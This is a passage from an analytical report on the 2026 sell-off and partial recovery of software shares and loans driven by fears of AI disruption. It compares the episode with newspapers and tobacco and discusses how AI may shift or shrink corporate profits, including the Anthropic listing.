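Goldman Sachs also inferred from the lower multiple that investors had stopped pricing software for growth of 15% to 20% a year and now priced it for 5% to 10%. In Snider's written version, the 15% to 20% is the revenue growth that analysts forecast for 2028, while the 5% to 10% is earnings growth, so the ten-point drop is only a rough guide to how far growth expectations fell.

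Neither range can describe growth far into the future, but a few years of slower growth are enough to explain the fall. Suppose a company has an 8% discount rate and its growth eventually settles at 5%. If it grows 7.5% a year before then instead of 17.5%, its price is 34% lower when that early period lasts five years and 39% lower when it lasts six. Long-term growth is the same in both cases, but it starts from much lower payouts when early growth is slower. In the six-year case, more than four fifths of the lost value comes from payouts after year ten.

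Cutting growth after year ten by about 1.5 percentage points would also produce a 37% loss, based on Goldman's April figures for high-growth shares. Prices alone cannot show which of the two scenarios investors had in mind.

Software shares may have fallen partly because investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of disruption. Christian Mueller-Glissmann, head of asset allocation research at Goldman Sachs, pointed out that most of the disrupting firms were private. Shareholders in established software companies therefore could not easily offset that risk by buying shares in the challengers.

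Even in March, investors paid 29% more for a dollar of software earnings than for one at the average S&P 500 company, down from an earlier premium that Hammond had put at more than 100%. Investors had stopped treating software as exceptional, but they were not pricing the sector for collapse.

### Other industries and the move into physical assets

The selling spread to publishing, advertising, media, legal services and IT consulting. Shares in these industries do not usually move closely with software, so Hammond concluded that AI disruption risk was the common cause. Several of the falls followed product launches, which supports his conclusion. Insurance shares dropped after reports that OpenAI had built insurance services into ChatGPT, and wealth managers' shares dropped after Altruist launched an AI tool for tax planning.

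Goldman Sachs asked its industry analysts in March how much of this fear made sense.

| Industry | Main fear | Analysts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Information services | Cheap AI tools replace paid data | Owners of proprietary data are safe; FactSet, which relies on widely available filings, is exposed |
| Insurance brokers | Customers buy simple cover through a chatbot | Brokers of home, car and very small business insurance are exposed; the fall in large brokers went too far |
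| Commercial property services | AI automates valuations and matches buyers with sellers | Fears "significantly overstated" because deals are local and negotiated |
| Advertising | AI creates and places advertisements | Agencies and middlemen lose business to Google and Meta |
| Temporary office staffing | AI does the bookkeeping and answers the calls | Robert Half is exposed, with about half its revenue from such work |

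The median forward P/E of the information services firms that Goldman covers fell from 32 in June 2025 to 20 in March, almost the same percentage drop as for software. Their earnings were stable as well.

AI was still only one of several influences. Goldman compared industries' exposure to AI automation with the performance of their debt since January. Exposure explained 15% of the differences in performance between industries for high-grade bonds, 22% for riskier bonds and 16% for loans.

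Investors moved much of the money into companies that own physical assets, such as utilities, industrial firms and producers of raw materials. AI cannot copy a power grid the way it may be able to copy what a program does, and AI companies need more electricity and buildings as they grow. The S&P 500 fell 0.9% in February while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, rose 0.7%, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026).

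This rotation was only partly a reaction to AI disruption. Goldman Sachs' *Could Value Stocks Benefit from the AI Rout?* (2026) traced the recovery of cheap "old economy" shares to 2025, before the software rout. Industrial and materials companies also benefited from faster economic growth. Food producers and drug companies outperformed too, and because they depend less on the economic cycle, their gains are better evidence that investors were seeking safety from AI.

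### Why lenders depend less on the distant future

Investors also sold software companies' bonds and loans. Lenders have less reason than shareholders to worry about how a company will do in the 2040s, because a loan pays fixed amounts and usually falls due within a few years.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million, of which $75 million is terminal value, and has $40 million of debt due in five years. If investors halve the terminal value, the company is worth $62.5 million. The value of its shares falls from $60 million to $22.5 million, a loss of 62.5%, but the company is still worth more than it owes. If it had owed $70 million, the lender would be $7.5 million short.

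Many software borrowers are closer to the second case. Private equity firms bought them with large amounts of borrowed money, and some later had them borrow more to pay their owners a dividend. Loans for such dividends made up about 10% of technology loans issued since 2021, according to Goldman Sachs.

Refinancing indirectly exposes lenders to the distant future. A heavily indebted company rarely repays a large loan out of five years' profits. It borrows again, and the new lender has to be confident in the company's next five years. Lenders also cannot rely on gains from successful borrowers to cover losses on the others, because even the most successful borrower repays only what it owes.

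In March, software made up 16% of syndicated loans, which banks arrange and sell to many investors, and 22% of the loans held by business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms. It made up only about 5% of corporate bonds. The rating agency KBRA also put software's share at 22%, or $224 billion, using the accounts of more than 2,400 mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms.

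The 16% is less certain, because it depends on what counts as software. Reuters' *Software companies face higher borrowing costs, tougher scrutiny as AI threatens businesses* (2026) quotes the rating agency Fitch, whose figures imply about 10% for the same market. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that half of software loans were rated B− or lower, well below investment grade.

Low ratings can worsen a fall in prices. The main buyers of syndicated loans are funds called collateralized loan obligations (CLOs). They typically limit loans rated CCC, a step or more below B−, to 7.5% of their holdings. If rating agencies downgrade many software loans at once, CLOs have a reason to sell even when they expect the borrowers to pay.

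Shamshad Ali, a credit strategist at Goldman, nevertheless expected no general wave of defaults, because the economy was healthy and interest rates were falling. Borrowers also had time to repay, because by Fitch's calculation only 0.5% of software loans fell due in 2026 and 6% in 2027.

### What happened to the loans

Interest rates then rose, which removed one of Ali's two reasons. Most of these loans have floating rates, so borrowers' interest bills rose too. By October, $131 billion of US leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies) were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, a common threshold for distress. That was 8.3% of the market, up from 4.3% at the end of 2025 (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *Stress in the system*).

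Software accounted for 32% of the distressed loans but only 12% of the index. If both percentages are by value, about 22% of software loans were in distress, compared with 6% of all other loans. Higher interest rates cannot explain most of that gap, because they hurt indebted companies in every industry.

Loans that private funds make directly look healthier. *Private Credit Q3 2026 Performance Review* (Swedroe, 2026) cites an index of about 23,000 such loans, in which the average software loan was valued at 97 cents on the dollar at the end of September. Most of the markdown came in the first quarter, and values then stabilised. But fund managers estimate these values themselves, while the prices of syndicated loans come from trading.

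Defaults have been slower to appear. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *Private credit is under growing strain, despite industry's upbeat tone* found that bad loans at four large funds reached five-year highs in the second quarter, but mainly among healthcare companies and businesses hurt by high oil prices. The law firm Proskauer (2026) found that the overall default rate on private loans fell to 2.41% in the third quarter, while defaults among software and technology borrowers rose.

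Default rates also leave out some struggling borrowers, because lenders can give them more time to repay. The Business Times' *Private credit* reports that Moody's counted defaults at 4% of the private borrowers it assessed over the year to June, or 5.8% including extended maturities and interest paid with more debt.

Loan extensions have become common among software companies. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reports that most of the year's private loans to software companies were refinancings or extensions by existing lenders, and that new lenders were hard to find. Some companies have also extended syndicated loans, as the security firm Proofpoint did in July with $4.3 billion of debt. Software's share of direct lending to private-equity-owned companies fell from 22% in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Lenders were still willing to finance companies that offered high interest or seemed safe from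 AI. Several considered financing the purchase of Actimize, which makes financial compliance software.

The extensions may only have postponed the problem, depending on whether borrowers can refinance. More than half of the distressed syndicated loans are due within three years. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, warned in November that a wave of refinancing could worsen the sector's troubles, according to *Wird es für SAP, ServiceNow & Co. noch schlimmer?* (2026). Swedroe sees no such wave among direct loans, because 90% of the software loans in his data mature between 2028 and 2032, with no more than 23% in any one year.

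### The recovery in share prices

On 7 April, close to the low, Oppenheimer called technology shares a "value opportunity". Goldman Sachs noted that earnings estimates had risen more for technology than for any other sector worldwide, yet the sector's global price-to-earnings ratio had fallen below those of industrial and consumer staples companies.

From July to September, the S&P 500 software and services index had its best quarter since 2020. On 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. Sunil credits strong results from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, partnerships with AI developers, and heavy spending on security as AI made cyberattacks easier. Analysts' forecast for the sector's earnings growth in 2026 had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

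Better forecasts explain only part of the rebound. After falling 26%, the index needed to rise 35% to return to its starting level, and it rose more than that. The upgrade to 2026 growth raised expected earnings for the year by about 6%, and another six months of growth might have added 10% to the twelve-month forecast. Investors were therefore paying at least 15% more for each dollar of expected earnings than in April, which means that they had regained some confidence in later years or required a lower return.

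Software shares lost some of their gains in the autumn, although they held up better than chip shares in the November technology sell-off. By late November the S&P 500's software index was slightly down for the year, according to Herbert (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Individual companies' share prices had changed far more.

| Company | Main business | Share price in 2026, to late November |
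|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Security | +72% |
| Salesforce | Customer records and sales | more than −30% |
| Adobe | Design and marketing | more than −30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting | −58% |

Both security companies had been up more than 100% in early October, so CrowdStrike had since lost at least 14%. Intuit's shares would have to rise 138% to return to their January price.

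The gaps between software shares were still wide at the start of December. finanzen.ch's *Citi sortiert Favoritenliste neu* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a November note in which Citigroup put the software sector's loss over three months at about 5%. Appian, which sells tools for automating office processes, gained 48% over the same period. Citigroup was more cautious about vendors that depend on small and medium-sized businesses, partly because personal AI agents could slow their growth. Many of Intuit's customers are small businesses.

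### Whether the recovery proved the fear wrong

Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays told Herbert that investors had stopped seeing the whole sector as troubled and were now separating lasting winners from the rest. The split between security companies and Intuit fits this description, but sorting companies cannot by itself raise an index.

Suppose ten software firms are worth $100 each, and investors come to believe that AI will destroy 90% of the value of three of them, without knowing which three. Each firm's value falls to $73, so the group loses 27%, about as much as software shares fell in the real sell-off. If investors then find out which three are in danger, seven firms return to $100 and three drop to $10, which leaves the group still down 27%.

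The S&P index regained nearly all its losses, so investors must also have become more optimistic about software overall. They may have decided that AI would do less damage than they had feared, or that the winners would gain more from it. However, the index is weighted towards the largest companies, and Microsoft, the largest, recovered strongly, so the typical software company has probably recovered less.

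Security is the clearest case in which investors' fears were mistaken. Early in the year they sold security shares when Anthropic announced a tool that scans code for weaknesses. Poonen thought this reaction was far out of proportion. By October the share prices of the leading security companies had doubled, partly because AI had increased the demand for protection.

Investors still have doubts about Salesforce and Adobe, whose shares are each down just over 30%. That is close to the 29% loss Goldman calculated for a high-growth share whose long-term growth drops by one percentage point. On the same figures, Intuit's 58% loss corresponds to a drop of about four points. Higher bond yields and weaker near-term prospects could account for some of these losses, so the losses do not reflect only what investors expect from AI.

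In March, Borges had recommended Salesforce as well as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Even a specialist who expected investors to become more selective could not reliably tell which companies they would favour, although the figures for the year also include losses from before her recommendation.

udn's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌* (2026) reports that Jamieson noted software firms were selling few new shares. This suggests that confidence is still limited, because more firms would probably be raising money if their owners thought prices had fully recovered.

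Strong profits in 2026 cannot settle the argument, because the shares fell while profits were rising. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Sunil that disruption had come much more slowly than some on Wall Street expected, which leaves open whether it will come later. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to established firms. Private lenders will face a test at about the same time. Tony Yoseloff of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner warned in The Business Times' *Hedge funds flag growing private credit risks amid rising rates* (2026) that a large amount of private debt will come due in 2027 and 2028, after years in which about a third of US private credit went to software.

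## What newspapers and tobacco suggest about disrupted industries

In February and March 2026, Ben Snider argued that investors should not expect software shares to rebound quickly, because shares in a disrupted industry keep falling until its earnings forecasts stop falling. His precedents were US newspapers in the 2000s and tobacco companies in the late 1990s.

The reasoning is plausible. Investors who doubt an industry's distant profits cannot check them, so they watch the next year's forecasts instead. While analysts keep cutting those forecasts, nobody knows how far the decline will go. Once the forecasts level off, investors can base a price on them.

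Yahoo Finance's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors* quotes Snider as saying that near-term earnings would in many cases be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". In March he wrote that a recovery would probably require either more clarity about AI's effect on business or much lower valuations, though it might come more easily for companies with strong moats. In February, Goldman had expected Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks to recover and Salesforce and DocuSign to lag, according to The Daily Upside's *Wall Street's AI Anxiety-Induced Software Selloff Gets a Reality Check*.

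### Newspapers

Goldman's accounts give the same average fall in newspaper shares, about 95%, but differ on how long it took. Snider's February note dates the fall from 2002 to 2009, while Goldman Sachs's March report describes a five-year fall in the early 2000s. Five years from 2002 would end in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. The accounts are consistent if 2002 is only where Goldman's data begin, because shares in large publishers such as Gannett fell for about five years, from a peak around 2004 to a low in early 2009.

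Newspapers earned most of their money from advertising, and classified advertisements for jobs, cars and homes were especially profitable. Websites such as Craigslist offered the same service free or for much less. According to the industry association, newspaper advertising revenue peaked at about $49 billion in 2005 and fell to about $28 billion in 2009. Classified revenue dropped from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in 2009.

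Doubts about terminal value alone cannot produce a 95% loss. If three quarters of a company's value lies more than ten years ahead, its shares fall 75% when investors write off all of that value. For the shares to fall 95%, investors must also write off four fifths of the value of the first ten years' payouts.

When a company has debt, a smaller fall in the value of its business can cause such a loss. If a publisher's debt equals 40% of its value, a 57% fall in the value of the business wipes out 95% of the value of its shares. Several publishers had borrowed heavily, including McClatchy, which bought the larger Knight Ridder in 2006. The 95% loss therefore overstates how much value the newspaper business itself lost to the internet.

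The case still supports Snider's warning against buying early. An investor who bought after newspaper shares had halved would have lost 90% of their investment by the time the shares hit their low.

The newspaper example is weaker evidence that stable earnings ended the fall in share prices. Goldman found that newspaper shares reached their low slightly before earnings forecasts stabilised. But the whole US stock market also reached its low in March 2009, and the recession that had cut advertising budgets ended a few months later. Newspaper shares might have recovered for the same reasons as the rest of the market. Advertising revenue kept falling for years afterwards, so publishers must have steadied their earnings largely by cutting costs.

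### Tobacco

The threat to tobacco companies came from the courts. US states sued cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in November 1998 the main companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004, *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*).

Goldman reported that tobacco shares fell by more than 50% in 1997 and 1998, and reached their low only as the settlement reduced uncertainty and the earnings outlook stabilised. The record of Philip Morris, the largest company, is quite different. It sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and also sold food and beer. The table uses figures from its 1998 annual report and its accounts for 2000.

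| Quarter | Philip Morris share price | Earnings per share for the year |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 1997 | high of $48.13 | $2.58 |
| April to June 1998 | low of $34.75 | $2.20 |
| October to December 1998 (settlement) | high of $59.50 | $2.20 |
| January to March 2000 | low of $18.69 | $3.75 |
| October to December 2000 | high of $45.94 | $3.75 |

The industry leader's shares fell by 28% before the settlement and by 69% after it. Goldman may have measured tobacco shares against a rising market, or included smaller companies that fell further. Either way, the leader's worst losses came after the period Goldman describes.

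They also came while profits were rising. Philip Morris's earnings per share were low in 1998 because it charged $3.1 billion of settlement costs against that year's profit. Without those costs and some severance payments, its US cigarette profit rose by 9.4%. Total earnings per share then grew in both 1999 and 2000.

Philip Morris could raise its earnings because it passed the cost of the settlement on to smokers. In 1998 it shipped 3.2% fewer cigarettes in the United States, which cost it $450 million in revenue, but higher prices added $2.1 billion. The average price of a pack rose from $1.96 just before the settlement to $2.95 at the end of 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Once-Wheezing Philip Morris Lights Up Dow Jones* (2001).

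The settlement had also left other lawsuits open. In October 1999 a Florida court allowed a jury to award punitive damages to a whole class of smokers at once. *Tobacco chiefs sell shares in their own company* (Wilbur, 1999) reported that the total could have exceeded $300 billion and that tobacco shares fell sharply. According to Just Food (2000), Philip Morris's chairman told shareholders in 2000 that the share price was low mainly because investors were concerned about legal challenges and society's view of the industry.

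At the low of $18.69, the company's dividend was 10.3% of the share price. With the 8% discount rate from earlier examples, the constant-growth formula implies that investors expected dividends to shrink by about 2.3% a year forever. Payments after year ten would then account for only 37% of the share's value.

### What happened to tobacco shareholders afterwards

Philip Morris shares gained 90% in 2000, well before the company's legal uncertainty was resolved. In July of that year, a Florida jury awarded damages of $145 billion. Philip Morris's part was almost $74 billion, while the whole company had been worth only about $43 billion at its low. Investors bought the shares anyway because many analysts expected higher courts to overturn the verdict. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Downtrodden Tobacco Stocks Making a Comeback* reported that some analysts still considered the legal outlook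 uncertain.

Findings on whether the settlement helped or hurt shareholders depend on when a study's data end. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) followed $1 invested from August 1995 to September 1999. It grew to $1.71 in Philip Morris and $1.28 in RJR-Nabisco, against $2.28 in the S&P 500, and Dahiya and Yermack concluded that the settlements had destroyed a great deal of shareholders' wealth. *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004), with data to 2002, found that tobacco shares had returned more than other companies' shares.

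Later shareholders did well for a long time. By August 2005 Altria, Philip Morris's renamed parent company, was paying a dividend of $3.20 a share each year. That was 17% of the purchase price for someone who had bought at the low in 2000.

The decline in smoking eventually hurt tobacco investors' returns. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) studied nine large tobacco companies around the world. All nine beat their home stock markets from 2008 to 2016 and lagged them from 2016 to 2023. The number of cigarettes Altria sold fell by half between 2008 and 2023, but its revenue after inflation fell by only about 13%. Most of the companies maintained or raised their profit per cigarette until 2016, but several could not do so afterwards.

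Investors in early 2000 correctly expected smoking to decline, but they undervalued tobacco shares. Companies raised prices, which delayed the damage by more than fifteen years, and shareholders collected large dividends in the meantime.

### How well the precedents fit software

Two cases are too few to establish a rule. If only half of all disrupted industries fit this pattern, two picked at random would both fit it a quarter of the time. Goldman also did not pick at random. In the February podcast, Hammond said his team had searched history for similar episodes and identified these two. Such a search tends to turn up industries whose shares fell far and stayed down, because investors soon forget a scare that passes. Estimating a proper base rate would require a list of every industry whose shares fell on fears of disruption, compiled without regard to what happened next.

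On 2 April 1993, Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack to compete with cheap brands, and its shares fell 23% in a day. Shares in other consumer companies, such as Coca-Cola and Campbell's Soup, also fell because investors feared that famous brands could no longer charge more than their rivals. By 1998 Marlboro had 35% of the US market, and Philip Morris's shares had long since recovered. The 1993 scare is closer to the fear about software than a lawsuit is, because both involve cheap competitors threatening an established firm's prices.

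Hammond described the tobacco episode as more about legislation than technology. Its economic effect was almost the opposite of what investors fear from AI. The settlement raised costs for nearly every cigarette maker at once and made new brands harder to launch by restricting advertising. The companies could then raise prices together, and addicted customers mostly kept paying. AI, by contrast, lowers the cost of entering the software market and pushes prices down.

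Newspapers are the closer match, because a new technology gave their customers a cheaper substitute. The usual objection, which Borges also raised, is that software firms can use AI themselves.

But nearly all newspapers used the internet too. Between 2005 and 2009, their annual online advertising revenue rose by about $0.7 billion, while their print advertising revenue fell by more than $22 billion. They had readers online but could not charge as much there as they had in print. Similarly, access to AI will protect a software firm only if revenue from its new product replaces what it loses on the old one.

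Software firms have some advantages that newspapers lacked. An advertiser could move to a website in an afternoon, whereas a company that leaves its payroll or accounting system has to move years of records and retrain its staff. Software customers also pay for the product itself, while newspapers depended on advertisers, who had no reason to stay once they could reach buyers more cheaply elsewhere.

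### Snider's forecast and the events of 2026

Software shares nevertheless recovered within months. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven "SaaSpocalypse"?* (2026) divided the software companies in the S&P 500 into seven groups and weighted every company equally. The average share fell 27% from the end of 2025 to 10 April and had regained about 94% of that loss by autumn.

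| Group | Loss regained by autumn | Median forward P/E: January | April low | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | more than all | 27.1 | 24.8 | 46.8 |
| Data and AI | more than all | 57.5 | 45.5 | 88.2 |
| Workplace and business | 83% | 20.4 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Technology giants | 63% | 26.3 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| Industry-specific | 41% | 26.6 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| Design and creative | 32% | 24.2 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
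| Consumer and internet | 11% | 37.6 | 22.6 | 16.2 |
| All software | 94% | 26.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

The sector as a whole rebounded quickly, which Snider had told investors not to expect. He was more accurate about the companies that AI can most easily replace, such as those that sell design tools or help with tax returns. Goldman's February list also held up fairly well, since the security companies it favoured made large gains and Salesforce fell.

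Hargreaves Lansdown concluded that much of the rebound came from higher profit forecasts, because the median multiple was even lower in autumn than in April. That would support Snider's emphasis on earnings, but the figures don't fully support the conclusion. For the average share to rise about 35% from its low with a slightly lower multiple, expected profits would have had to rise about 41% in roughly six months, far more than analysts' upgrades to the sector's forecasts suggest. The two figures probably describe different companies. Large gains in security shares lifted the average price, while the median multiple shows that investors remained doubtful about the typical software firm.

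Investors' changing tastes probably also helped. The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI's grip* noted that software's gains in May coincided with a slide in chip shares. Philip Morris similarly gained in 2000 as investors abandoned technology companies. Whatever an unpopular industry's earnings, its shares can recover partly because investors want to leave a popular one.

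The rebound does not refute Snider's rule in its strict form, because the rule concerns industries whose earnings forecasts fall and later stabilise, and software's had not fallen. For the same reason, the rule could not be used to predict when software shares would stop falling. Snider recognised in March that the earnings outlook had "barely begun to weaken", so his forecast of a slow recovery assumed that software earnings would fall, as newspapers' had. They had not fallen by December.

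Philip Morris in 1999 and 2000 is a better precedent for what happened. Its shares fell even though profits were growing, because investors feared for its distant future, and the shares rebounded before anyone knew whether the fear was justified.

The newspaper precedent could still become relevant if software profits start to fall. Newspapers' advertising revenue did not peak until 2005, ten years after Craigslist began, and ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026.

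## Whether AI shrinks total profits or moves them between firms

When US newspapers lost their classified advertisements to websites such as Craigslist, which charged little or nothing, much of the lost revenue stayed with the employers, car dealers and landlords who had been paying for the advertisements. Investors who held only newspaper shares lost almost everything, but those who held the whole stock market also owned many companies that could now advertise more cheaply.

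In calculating a 15% loss for the S&P 500, Goldman assumes that the combined growth of the index's companies slows. If AI only moves profits from one company in the index to another, the index's terminal value need not fall.

### A software firm and its customer

Suppose an index contains a software firm worth $100 million and a manufacturer worth $300 million that rents its software. As in the earlier examples, both have an 8% discount rate, 5% growth and a 75% terminal share. Investors then learn that AI will cut the software firm's payouts by a third from year eleven onward. The lost payouts are worth $25 million today.

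| Who receives the $25 million | Software firm | Manufacturer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (before the news) | $100m | $300m | $400m |
| The manufacturer keeps it all | $75m | $325m | $400m |
| The manufacturer keeps $10m and cuts its own prices with the rest | $75m | $310m | $385m |
| A private AI developer | $75m | $300m | $375m |
| A private AI developer, one fifth owned by the manufacturer | $75m | $305m | $380m |

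If the manufacturer keeps the whole saving, the software firm's shares fall by 25%, the manufacturer's rise by 8%, and the index does not change. If a private developer gets the saving instead, the index falls by about 6%.

The index can also fall even if all the profit stays within it, because investors may trust the new owner's profits less. If they required a 9% return on the manufacturer's extra payouts instead of 8%, those payouts would add only about $17 million to its value, and the index would lose $8 million.

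### Ways for value to leave the index

Consumers gain when competition forces companies to pass on their savings. The manufacturer's rivals can buy the same AI tools and undercut it, and this is more likely to have happened by the late 2030s than by next year. Other savings go to customers outside the index from the start. Sanofi, which is cutting its use of ServiceNow, is outside the index because it is French, and the property manager that replaced Salesforce is far too small to be included.

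AI can turn wages into profits, though workers with scarce skills can take part of the gain. If companies pay $5 in wages for every $1 of profit, a 4% saving on wages raises pre-tax profits by 20%, provided shareholders keep the saving. Investors seem to have expected something like this after ChatGPT appeared. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) cites earlier work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who scored companies by how much AI could affect their employees' tasks. Shares in the most exposed companies gained about 5% relative to the least exposed.

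Governments could also take some of the profits. Raising the US federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% would leave a fully taxed company with 72 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, about 9% less.

Profits could also move to foreign AI developers, and two Chinese model releases show how investors reacted to that threat. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 with those around Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them.

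| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. Shares of Amazon and Meta, which buy chips, rose slightly. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other leading models, so it looked more like one extra competitor. Chinese developers that sold little besides AI models had the heaviest losses.

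Taboga argues that open-weight models move profits along the AI supply chain without eliminating them. Customers also pay for computing capacity, support, data protection and integration with their other software, and established companies still control much of that. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. In the eighteen months after R1, demand for AI chips did not fall and use of closed models kept growing. The share price changes are weaker evidence, because companies also reported results in both periods and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed during the second.

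### What changes when an AI developer lists its shares

S&P 500 companies can own part of a private AI developer before it goes public. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). So if $100 of value moves from a software company in the index to Anthropic, about $21 stays in the index through those two stakes.

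AI developers also pay suppliers. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026. Those costs equaled 55% of revenue, and much of the money probably went to cloud companies in the S&P 500, although only part of what they received was profit.

Listing a developer's shares lets ordinary investors buy a claim on its future profits at the market price, but does not by itself move any profit. If the developer joins the S&P 500, funds that track the index have to own the shares.

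If a fund has $4 million invested in the $400 million index from the example, and a developer worth $100 million joins the index, the fund sells $0.8 million of its old shares to buy the developer's. From then on, profits that move from the software firm to the developer stay inside the index. But the price the fund paid already included the developer's earlier gains, so those gains went to the earlier owners.

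Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The shares fell below $83 five days later during a wider technology sell-off.

Anthropic can't join the S&P 500 before late November 2027. *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (Zoller, 2026) explains that the index requires a company to have twelve months of trading, a net profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined, and at least 10% of its shares publicly held. The offering covered only about 6%, and Anthropic had a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter.

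Anthropic's losses overstate how far it is from meeting the profit rule. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half, but about $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar financing, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million. Other indexes have looser rules. The Nasdaq 100 could add the company on 21 December, according to Wang's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (2026).

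OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and planned to go public in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

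Goldman Sachs has a commercial interest here, since it and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering.

### The size of the pie and the share of the pie

In July and August 2026, Goldman distinguished between the "size of the pie", or the total profits available, and the "share of the pie", or how companies divide them. A change in total profits can move an index much more than a shift of profits between companies, because in a shift one company's gain offsets another's loss.

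If an index held 500 equally large companies and each gained or lost 30% independently of the others, the index would typically move by only about 1.3%. If every company instead lost 10% of its payouts after year ten, the index would fall by 7.5%. Individual gains and losses offset each other less in the real S&P 500 because a few companies dominate it.

A shared loss may also raise the return that investors require. If that return rose from 8% to 8.25% in the same example, the fall would nearly double, to 14.5%.

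### Whether $19 trillion is too much for AI

Total profits also limit how much all the AI winners can be worth together. In November 2025 the Goldman analysts Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared the rise in AI-related companies' value with what AI might add to the US economy. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that these companies had gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The total covers chip companies, hyperscalers and the three largest private AI developers, which account for almost $1 trillion of it.

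Wilson and Chang estimated that the extra income generative AI would bring to US owners of capital has a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The market gain matched the top of that range.

Any such estimate depends on the discount rate, how much AI raises output, and how much of the increase goes to owners instead of workers. The ten-year productivity boost Goldman expected from AI would eventually raise US output and company earnings by roughly 15%, according to Lichtenberg.

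The comparison does not prove that investors overpaid by $11 trillion. AI explains only part of the hyperscalers' rise, because they also earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud computing. The $8 trillion also covers only the United States, while AI suppliers sell abroad too. But the gains of chip companies and private AI developers alone exceeded $8 trillion, and companies that use AI will keep some of the benefit. If these users kept a quarter, US gains would justify only $6 trillion for the suppliers.

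AI suppliers could also be worth more than AI adds to total profits if they take existing profits from other companies. A $19 trillion gain could consist of $8 trillion of new value and $11 trillion taken from other companies. But investors would then have marked down those companies by about $11 trillion. The software sell-off of early 2026 erased only about $1 trillion from the S&P 500's software and services companies in its worst week or so, and they later regained most of that.

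Wilson and Chang warned of a "fallacy of aggregation", in which investors value each company as if it will be among the winners. Suppose three developers compete for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to whichever one wins it. If investors value each at $500 billion, the implied chances of winning add up to 150%. Investors can make the same mistake along the supply chain, because a chip company's revenue is a cloud company's cost. In June, Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Covello argued in the bank's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that chip companies could not remain the only ones to profit while their customers had yet to show a return.

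Private developers' valuations have since risen sharply. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the start of December. If OpenAI reached its target valuation, the two would be worth $2.65 trillion, nearly three times what the three largest developers were worth a year earlier. AI also became much more capable over that year, so an updated estimate of its benefits might be higher too.

### Displacement risk

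Even if AI increases total output, people who own shares today may end up with less. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models an economy in which innovation raises output but also exposes existing firms and older workers to more competition. The gains go largely to new firms and younger people. Today's investors cannot buy shares in companies that do not exist yet, so even owning every listed share does not protect them. They therefore demand a higher return on shares in general, but accept a lower one on shares that do well when innovation speeds up.

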